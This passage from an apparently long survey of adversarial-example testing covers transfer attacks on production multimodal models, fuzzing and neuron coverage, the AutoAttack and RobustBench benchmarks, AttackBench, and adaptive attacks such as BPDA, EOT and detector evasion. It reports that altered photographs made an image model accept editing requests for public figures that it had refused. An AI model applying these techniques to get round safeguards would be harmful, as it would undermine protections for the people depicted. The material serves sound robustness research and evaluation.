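One experiment used eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, altered towards the phrase "fake news". Six production models were each asked five times per image whether the event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% of answers, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5% each, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%.

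In another they took ten celebrities and altered a photograph of each towards each of the other nine. Claude and GPT refuse to identify people, so the test covered four models:

| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

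Hiding an identity is thus much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The experiment with the clearest control tested image editing. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to make a new picture from ten unaltered photographs of public figures. After Zhang and colleagues altered the photographs towards AI-generated faces, the model accepted 86% of 100 requests. In a sample they checked by hand, most of the resulting pictures still showed the public figure.

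Images with prominent text were harder to attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, apparently because the models read the text. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot. Attacks on pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues also report from earlier work that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer much less reliably than images designed to make it misidentify what it is shown.

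The changes are sometimes visible. When Zhang and colleagues started from a random image and moved it towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words appeared in the result. They think this suggests that the attack draws features many models recognise, which would explain why it transfers. The result also casts doubt on the usual assumption that a change within the budget doesn't alter the picture's content.

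At a budget of 4/255, almost none of the celebrity attacks produced the chosen name, but this is weak evidence of robustness. At the same budget, an altered picture of an Apple Watch made most of the models recommend a cheaper Samsung watch instead, so the models are not generally safe from changes of this size. An attack may fail to transfer only because the substitute differs from the target in some way that matters. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, looked far more robust against attacks prepared on other networks than against PGD with its own gradients.

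A longer search on the substitute doesn't always help. Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro peaked at about 10,000 steps and then fell slightly, probably because the later steps exploited details of the CLIP models that Gemini does not share. A successful transfer is still as conclusive as any other adversarial example.

### Fuzzing and neuron coverage

Software testers search without gradients by using fuzzers, which make random changes to a program's inputs and check for crashes. Better fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input runs, and they keep inputs that reach new code as starting points for further changes. Code coverage is the share of the code that a set of tests has run.

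Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, which run nearly the same code on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, tested fifteen networks and found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of them. They proposed to count neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

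At a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most about a third of the neurons in any network, and under 2% in the ImageNet networks.

DeepXplore, their testing program, also addresses the lack of labels. A tester who makes large changes to an image can no longer assume that the old label is right, and checking thousands of new images by hand is expensive. DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least one of them must be wrong. The program starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network at random and changes the input to increase

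(sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for c) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated)

The first two terms make the networks' predictions differ, the third raises coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. DeepXplore follows the gradient of this sum, so it needs white-box access. Extra rules keep the inputs realistic. In most of the image tests, DeepXplore could only make the whole picture lighter or darker, and for Android malware it could add entries to an app's manifest file but not remove any.

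Pei and colleagues started with 2,000 inputs for each network and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, about one a second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was made slightly darker.

DeepXplore cannot find a mistake that all the networks make. The success of transfer attacks suggests that this is a bigger problem than Pei and colleagues thought. They considered it minor because developers train most networks independently, but independently trained networks often fail on the same altered image. DeepXplore's formula also directs the search away from such images, because it gives a higher score when the other networks keep their original answer.

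TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow (2018), is closer to an ordinary fuzzer and uses no gradients. It keeps a collection of inputs and repeats these steps:

1. Choose an input, with a preference for recent additions.
2. Change it at random. For images this means adding noise, if necessary within an L∞ budget. For text it means adding, deleting or replacing a character.
3. Run the network and record some of its internal outputs, often just the logits or the layer before them.
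4. Find the most similar record so far. If it is further away than a set distance, add the new input to the collection.
5. If the input triggers the error that the tester is looking for, report it.

Step 4 replaces neuron coverage, which Odena and Goodfellow considered too easy to satisfy. They cite Sun and colleagues, who found that 25 random MNIST images activated nearly all of a classifier's neurons. Pei and colleagues reached only 57.7% to 83.6% coverage on three MNIST networks using all 10,000 test images. Coverage figures depend heavily on the network and the activation threshold.

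Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with a random search that ignored coverage. They trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately careless loss formula that could produce "not a number", which marks an invalid result. No MNIST image triggered the fault. In all ten runs, TensorFuzz found an input that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. A gradient attack would struggle here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to an invalid one.

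The next experiment cut a network's arithmetic from 32 bits to 16. Both versions gave the same answers on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz found disagreements near about 70% of the images it started from, and random search found none. The L∞ budget was 0.4, which is large even for MNIST. In a 24-hour test on a small language model, TensorFuzz made the model produce six of ten forbidden words, against one for random search. These results favour guided over unguided random search, but they don't show how TensorFuzz would compare with a gradient attack on tasks where both could work.

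### The case against neuron coverage

Code coverage is useful because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. The analogy with neurons is weaker, because a network's errors rarely come from a neuron that the tests never activated. In Pei and colleagues' own data, for example, the standard test files for their PDF malware detectors activated every neuron, but DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each detector.

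They also ran DeepXplore on MNIST with and without the coverage term, three times each:

| Run | Coverage without → with the term | Disagreements without → with | Average change to the image without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements found by about a tenth each time. Pei and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile because many disagreements can share one cause and coverage makes the inputs more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance between the new images and the original, which also rises if the changes get bigger without becoming more varied.

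Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea more directly. They deliberately raised neuron coverage by adding a term that rewards it to existing adversarial attacks. Higher coverage led to fewer errors revealed, less natural-looking inputs and a less even spread of the network's answers over the classes. The last result undercuts the defence based on diversity, since tests that explore a network's behaviour more widely should not push its answers towards a few classes.

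A related objection, made in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), is that the errors found by high-coverage testing more likely come from the adversarial search that accompanies it than from the coverage itself. DeepXplore fits this explanation, as its search found more errors without the coverage term. TensorFuzz fits it less well, because its search found almost nothing without coverage. This may be because DeepXplore follows a gradient, while TensorFuzz has only its record of new activity to guide it. Coverage can thus help guide a search that has no gradient, even if a high coverage figure doesn't show that a test was thorough.

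Other researchers have tried to fix the measure. One refinement divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond that range. A third checks whether two neurons in neighbouring layers change together while the other neurons in one of those layers keep the same signs. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) built a tool that computes six such measures. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) instead weigh parts of the network by importance, and report that this helps assess how varied a test set is.

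Finer measures are harder to satisfy, but that alone does not show that they are related to faults. The 2019 critique found adversarial examples throughout the small regions that such measures define, while natural images were sparse there. A test set could therefore cover many regions with inputs that no user would submit. The dispute has continued over measures based on the combined outputs of a whole layer, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) published a critical review of one of them.

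## Standard attack suites and testing many models

Every search described so far fails on some models, and most have settings that a tester can choose badly. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 along with Auto-PGD and the DLR loss, runs four attacks with fixed settings on every model, so two people who test the same model should get almost the same result.

### The four attacks and the worst-case rule

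| Attack | How it searches | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss until any wrong label appears | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Aims at one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target class |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces the target class | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target class |
| Square Attack | Tries random squares, using only the model's scores | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

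FAB, short for "fast adaptive boundary", is an earlier attack by Croce and Hein. At each step it treats the border between the correct class and the target class as flat, and uses this approximation to find a small change that crosses it. As with label-only attacks, the attack counts as a success only if the final change is within ε.

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet. Without targets, FAB would need the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

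Targeting one class at a time also tends to work better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has equally small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models. Extra computing may explain part of this, because the targeted version had nine runs per image, compared with five for the untargeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted version because Square Attack was at least as strong as either on MNIST.

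AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. The combination usually breaks only slightly more images than the best single attack. On 44 of the 49 models in Croce and Hein's main test, the difference was at most one percentage point, and the largest was 2.2 points. The main benefit is that the tester does not have to know in advance which attack will work. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, but each of the others fell much further behind on at least one model, the cross-entropy attack by as much as 89 points, FAB by 59 and Square Attack by at least 70.

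### The 2020 results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models (ones that always give the same output for the same image) from recent papers on defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them. The median reduction was about 4 points, so the typical paper overstated its model's robustness only moderately, but 13 models had reductions of more than 10 points, including 8 with reductions of more than 30.

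Small differences between the reported and retested accuracy may mean little, because some of the original papers used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models from the original code. Neither could plausibly explain a drop of 30 points. The 49 models are not a random sample of defences, because several authors did not reply or could not supply a model.

For the one exception, AutoAttack left 52.84% of images correctly classified, and the original paper reported 52.81%. The paper had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image, about 19 times as many as AutoAttack's gradient attacks take. So a careful tester with enough computing power can match the standard suite, but few of the papers came close to matching it.

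Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, whose output for the same image may vary. They had to change the suite for these defences, so they averaged 20 gradients at each step, left out FAB and shortened Square Attack. Measured accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

They do not claim that AutoAttack is the strongest possible attack. They propose it as the minimum test for any new defence.

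### Computing cost

An image that survives all four attacks uses up their full allowance:

100 + (9 × 100) + (9 × 100) = 1,900 gradient steps, plus 5,000 queries

If 6,000 images survive, the total is 11.4 million gradient steps and 30 million queries. Each query runs the network once. Each step of Auto-PGD also works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, and a step of FAB takes more computation than that.

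AutoAttack saves work by running its attacks in sequence and dropping each image as soon as one of them breaks it. For example, a model might classify 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, so the other 1,000 need no attack. The cross-entropy attack might then break 2,700 images and the targeted DLR attack another 300, leaving 6,000 that survive every attack. The 2,700 images take at most 100 steps each and the 300 take at most 1,000 each, for a total of at most 570,000 steps. Running every attack on all 3,000 broken images would take 5.7 million steps and up to 15 million queries.

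The order of the attacks affects the amount of computation needed but, apart from chance, not the final accuracy. It also affects how useful each attack seems. The last attack runs only on the images that the others failed to break, so the number it breaks in such a run is a poor measure of its strength.

A robust model takes longer to test than a weak one of the same size because inputs that survive an attack take more computation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports run times on a single Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. A CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 62.82% took 11.8 hours. Another network with the same architecture, tested under an L2 budget, had a robust accuracy of 78.80% and took 15.1 hours. At 11.8 hours each, testing 100 models on one such processor would take about seven weeks.

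### Sampling error

Robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly drawn images, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At an accuracy of 60%, it works out as follows:

| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000, which is too many for an attack that needs a lot of computation, so Croce and colleagues chose 5,000 at random and used the same ones for every model. AutoAttack's random choices affect the results much less than the choice of images does. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was below 0.02 points in every case.

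The margin for the difference between two models can be smaller than these figures suggest if both are tested on the same images. Suppose one model classifies 61% of 10,000 attacked images correctly and another classifies 60% correctly. If the first model alone is right on 300 images and the second alone on 200, the margin for the difference is about ±0.4 points, and the one-point lead is probably real. If those counts are 1,550 and 1,450, the margin is ±1.1 points and the lead may be due to chance. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so a tester needs each model's result on every image to tell them apart.

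### RobustBench

Models evaluated with the same test can be ranked together. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, around AutoAttack. RobustBench uses a model's worst-case result, whereas an earlier benchmark, DeepSec, averaged results over several attacks, which lets weak attacks raise the score.

A model can enter if it meets these conditions:

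- its output generally has a non-zero gradient with respect to the input;
- it always gives the same output for the same image;
- it does not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies an image;
- a public paper describes it, and its authors share the trained weights with the maintainers.

The technical conditions exclude models on which the standard attacks are unreliable. For example, a model that rounds its inputs may have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If a model's answer changes from run to run, it is unclear what robust accuracy means. And if a model solves an optimisation problem for every image, computing a gradient through the whole process is very difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation. The maintainers need the weights because they run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the reported figures. They may list a model temporarily without its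 weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may discourage research on the excluded kinds of defence. But they argue that most of these defences, except those with provable guarantees, make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The RobustBench maintainers plan to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

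AutoAttack also warns of possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of a model whose robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

*VanillaBench* counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard in July 2026:

| Images and distance | Budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
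|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 results under the L∞ budget have risen. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best model in the 2020 study kept 59.53%. The leader in the RobustBench paper, a model from 2021, kept 66.58%, and the current leader keeps 75.28%. Progress seems to have slowed or moved elsewhere, because the newest CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench*'s count date from 2024, and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table had no later entries in April 2026. The top of the leaderboard may therefore not be the best result achieved by 2026.

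A model's place on the leaderboard depends on its architecture and training data as well as its training method. On CIFAR-100, one method holds both first and fifth place. It used 50 million synthetic training images both times, and kept 42.66% accuracy under attack with a large network and 38.77% with a smaller one. Another method, tested on a single architecture, kept 36.88% with extra training data and 30.03% without it. The leaderboard lists the architecture and any extra data, and a fair comparison of methods has to hold both constant.

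### How later attacks correct the leaderboard

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each model, one measured with AutoAttack and the lowest measured under any attack. Anyone may submit a result from another attack, and RobustBench ranks models by the lower figure.

The second-ranked CIFAR-100 model shows why this matters. It adds MeanSparse, an extra operation on internal features, to the top-ranked network. Under AutoAttack, this appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. A later test ran Auto-PGD with an approximation of the added operation's gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's figure. AutoAttack's warning had not detected the problem.

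The leading CIFAR-10 model also uses MeanSparse, and its 75.28% is the AutoAttack figure. An attack of the same kind may well lower it.

Such large corrections are rare on the CIFAR-100 table. Only 4 of its 38 models have a figure below AutoAttack's, and apart from the MeanSparse model the difference is at most 0.11 points. This is some evidence that AutoAttack is accurate for models that meet the entry rules. But all four corrected models are in the top five, and researchers probably attack the top models more often than the rest. The lower models may have no corrections only because nobody has tried to find any.

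### Small images and a single budget

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for 156 of the 186 models in RobustBench, so most of its results are for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Testing on small images takes less computation, but few real applications use them. The ImageNet ranking is closer to practice, but its models may take images of different sizes. The attacker can change each colour value by up to 4/255 regardless of image size, and so has more values to change when a model takes larger images.

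Croce and colleagues accept that a good benchmark score does not make a model safe to deploy. They consider the L∞ budget realistic where an attacker can submit a digital image directly, but say that physical-world attacks usually look quite different. In the benchmark's favour, they found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on ordinary images from other sources. However, the more robust models often also had higher clean accuracy, which alone could explain the result.

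A separate objection is that the choice of a single fixed budget, ε, is arbitrary. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) raise it in *AttackBench* and prefer to measure accuracy over a range of budgets. Durgule's networks illustrate the risk, since they were two points apart at one budget and 60 points apart at another. A fixed budget does let the maintainers compare models by one number with a manageable amount of computation. The objection is strongest when someone uses the ranking to choose a model for a setting where the attacker's real budget is unknown.

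Clean accuracy also matters when choosing a model, but the ranking leaves it out. *VanillaBench* compared robust models with published results for ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, though only ten CIFAR-100 models had an exact match. Which model is best depends on how often it will be attacked. The top-ranked CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The sixth has 85.21% and 38.72%, so it may be better for most users, who will seldom face an attack.

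### AttackBench: testing the attacks

RobustBench compares models under a fixed attack, while AttackBench compares many attacks on the same models. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original authors' code. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some robust and some not.

Published comparisons of attacks are often unfair because one attack uses more computing than another. AttackBench places a counter between the attack and the model and stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image. Each run of the network and each gradient computation counts as one pass, so a simple gradient attack can take 1,000 steps. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example found, whereas many implementations return only the last one. For attacks that need a fixed ε, it searches for the smallest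 ε at which they succeed.

The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved. Plot a model's robust accuracy under one attack against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area underneath. For the best possible curve, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best curve reaches zero. Then

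optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it always finds the smallest known change, and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies four test images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 6 steps of 1/255. Then ε₀ is 6, and the area under the best curve is the average of these four numbers, 3. Another attack finds changes of 1, 2 and 5 on the first three images and nothing on the fourth. The failure counts as 6, so the area is 3.5 and the optimality is (6 − 3.5) / (6 − 3), or 0.83. In a test at ε = 2, this attack would have scored the same as the best one, because both succeed on two of the four images.

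AttackBench averages each attack's optimality score over all the models that use the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ distance, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, untargeted Auto-PGD 97.5%, an early form of PGD 94.6%, and the one-step FGSM 62.9%. Auto-PGD therefore still beat simpler attacks when all had the same computing budget, though it led the early form of PGD by only about three percentage points. No attack scored 100% in any category, which supports combining several attacks.

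### One attack, several implementations

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. These are the scores for different implementations of Auto-PGD, where L1 is the sum of the changes to all colour values:

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART library) | 1 random start or 5 |
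| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) | 1 random start or 5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |
| ImageNet, L2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | DLR or cross-entropy loss |

ART's low scores do not necessarily mean its code is wrong. With five random starts, the attack used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller changes. In a test without such a limit, extra starts would normally help. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues point to the choice of loss. That may not be the whole explanation, since the original code and AdvLib scored about the same on CIFAR-10.

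Other differences are inefficiencies or errors. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack use more of their budget per step because they compute the gradients of two logits separately, when one gradient of their difference would be enough. An attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, so its failures can reveal faulty code. The Foolbox library's version of one attack succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under the L∞ distance. Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed, for example when some of the attack's starting points did not fool the model.

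A tester who downloads an attack under a familiar name may therefore run a much weaker version of it and overestimate the model's robustness. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, note that this could soon have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. If a developer uses a badly implemented attack to show compliance, a vulnerable system may pass.

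AttackBench also has limitations. It derives the best curve from the attacks it tests, so if all of them miss the same weakness, the strongest still scores close to 100%. It covers only gradient attacks, which excludes Square Attack. Its limit of 2,000 passes is far below the 8,800 or more that a full AutoAttack run uses on an image that withstands every attack. Its scores therefore apply to single attacks run with relatively few passes, not to whole suites.

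## Why standard attacks fail and how an attack is fitted to a defence

Even a correctly coded attack can fail because of how a defence works. The defence may contain a step with no useful gradient, its output may vary at random, or the attack's loss may reward changes that do not lead to a wrong answer. To build an adaptive attack, the tester identifies which of these problems the defence causes, then changes the gradient, the loss or the search to overcome them.

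In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined how common such problems were among the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and fitted attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their claims.

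### Rounding and the backward pass

Rounding is a simple example of a step without a useful gradient. Guo and colleagues proposed several ways to transform an image before classifying it, and one of them stores each colour value with fewer levels. Suppose that the defence allows eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1) and moves each value to the nearest one. Write r for the rounding and f for the loss of the classifier behind it. By the chain rule,

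slope of f(r(x)) = (slope of f at r(x)) × (slope of r at x)

The graph of r is a staircase, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The product is therefore zero, and PGD does not move the image from its starting point.

Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence when it computes the output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. Since rounding moves each value only slightly, the replacement can be g(x) = x, which has a slope of 1. The attack then uses the gradient of f at the rounded image as if it were the gradient at the original image.

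The defence rounds a colour value of 0.520 to 4/7, or 0.571. Suppose the loss rises as this value falls. PGD with steps of 2/255 lowers the value to 0.512, 0.504 and then 0.496. The first two still round to 0.571, but the third is below the midpoint, 0.5, and rounds to 3/7, or 0.429. The attacker has changed the value by 0.024, but the classifier receives a change of 0.143. If colour values are spread evenly, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move about 44% of them to a different level. Rounding cancels the changes to the rest. The defence therefore cancels some changes and enlarges others, and its apparent robustness comes largely from hiding which direction raises the loss.

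BPDA must use the replacement only in the backward pass, where gradients are computed. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attack was then optimised against a different model. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary gradient attack, because its gradients are approximate.

Some steps need a better replacement than g(x) = x. One is thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold, and Athalye and colleagues replaced this jump with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Without adversarial training, the defence had kept 50% accuracy against its designers' own attack at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The BPDA attack cut accuracy to 1% at half that budget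 and to 0% at the full budget.

When a network combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, a stronger attack reduced its accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is lower than with adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network on examples from their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist stronger ones.

A very long computation can also make a gradient unusable. PixelDefend cleans an image through a long series of network evaluations before classifying it, and the gradient through the whole series may shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. BPDA still runs the cleaning step but computes the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. An attack can also search only among images that the cleaning step does leave unchanged, so that it needs no gradient through that step.

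### Averaging over random draws

Some defences transform the image or switch off parts of the network at random. An attack that computes one gradient per step follows the gradient for a single random draw, which may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws before each step:

average gradient ≈ (1/n) × (sum of the gradients for n random draws)

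An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the average must have the correct sign. Suppose the true average for one colour value is 0.2 and single draws scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 10 draws 74%, and the average of 40 draws 90%.

Xie and colleagues defended ImageNet networks by resizing each image at random and adding a random border. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these transformations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They considered an attack using a larger set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled transformations from the whole range and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

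An attack on a randomised defence can fail because it averages the wrong thing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence called Mixup Inference, which blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the logits over the blends. Its designers ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the resulting changes to the image, which left about 57% accuracy. But averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending process at every step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the designers reported for the same network without the defence.

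ME-Net combines randomness with a step that has no useful gradient. It deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers tested it with BPDA but did not average over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues added an average over 40 draws:

| ME-Net version | BPDA alone | BPDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

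The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so here too adding ME-Net seems to have reduced robustness. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

Randomness also makes it harder to define a successful attack. One classifier in the 2020 study mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given run, so an attacker could beat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

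These are the main before-and-after figures from the 2018 study:

| Defence | Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformation | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

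The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from an image-generating network. The attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST.

### Detectors that the attack must also fool

Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious-looking images. An attack on such a defence has to both produce a wrong label and get the image accepted. A standard attack aims only at the wrong label and often produces images that are easy to detect.

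Roth and colleagues' detector, from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, shows why. It adds random noise to the image and measures how far the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. If the lead over any other class shrinks too much, the detector rejects the image. Some invented logits illustrate the calculation:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
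| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Adversarial example with the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network becomes unusually confident in the wrong label. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops right beside the border between two classes, where a little noise switches the label back. The detector catches both attacks. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more stable under noise but leaves the network too confident.

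Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They picked an ordinary image of another class and used PGD to minimise

sum of squared differences between the two images' logits

If an adversarial example has the same logits as an ordinary photograph, its predicted class leads the other classes by an ordinary margin. Roth and colleagues claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The new attack changed the label every time, and the detector caught 17% of the adversarial examples it produced. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation caught only 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new loss over random noise, the detector caught none, a lower rate than the one at which it mistakenly rejects ordinary images. The attack may not work if the classifier behind the detector has had adversarial training, because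 that makes it hard to give one image the logits of another.

Adding more detectors does not necessarily help. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks that defeated a combination of several detectors with small changes to the image, and concludes that the combination was not much stronger than its parts.

A loss can also fail when raising it does not bring the attacker closer to success. Yin and colleagues trained one detector per class. In one version of their defence, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and only the detector for that label checks the image. Their own attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes, although only one of them could affect the outcome. In another version, the detectors' scores themselves decide the label, and the attack raised the highest wrong score without lowering the correct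 one. Even a perfect search could fail on that loss, for example by raising every score equally.

Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only the score that mattered for that class. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the first version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for the second.

### Dummy classes

DUCAT, a defence that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, exploits the rule that standard attacks use to recognise success. The network has two outputs for each class, a real one and a dummy one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 logits instead of 10. Training pushes the network towards "cat" for ordinary images of cats and towards "dummy cat" for adversarially altered ones. If "dummy cat" has the highest logit, the system answers "cat".

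Here is how an attack on a picture of a cat might go, again with invented logits:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Truck | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 6 | 1 | 2 | cat |
| After a standard attack | 2 | 5 | 3 | cat |
| After a fitted attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | truck |

In the second row, the highest logit no longer belongs to "cat", so the attack counts as a success and stops. The system still gives the right answer. A real success requires

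max(cat, dummy cat) < highest logit among all the other classes

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built a loss that pushes both logits down. It is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses:

loss = α × (loss for "cat") + (1 − α) × (loss for "dummy cat")

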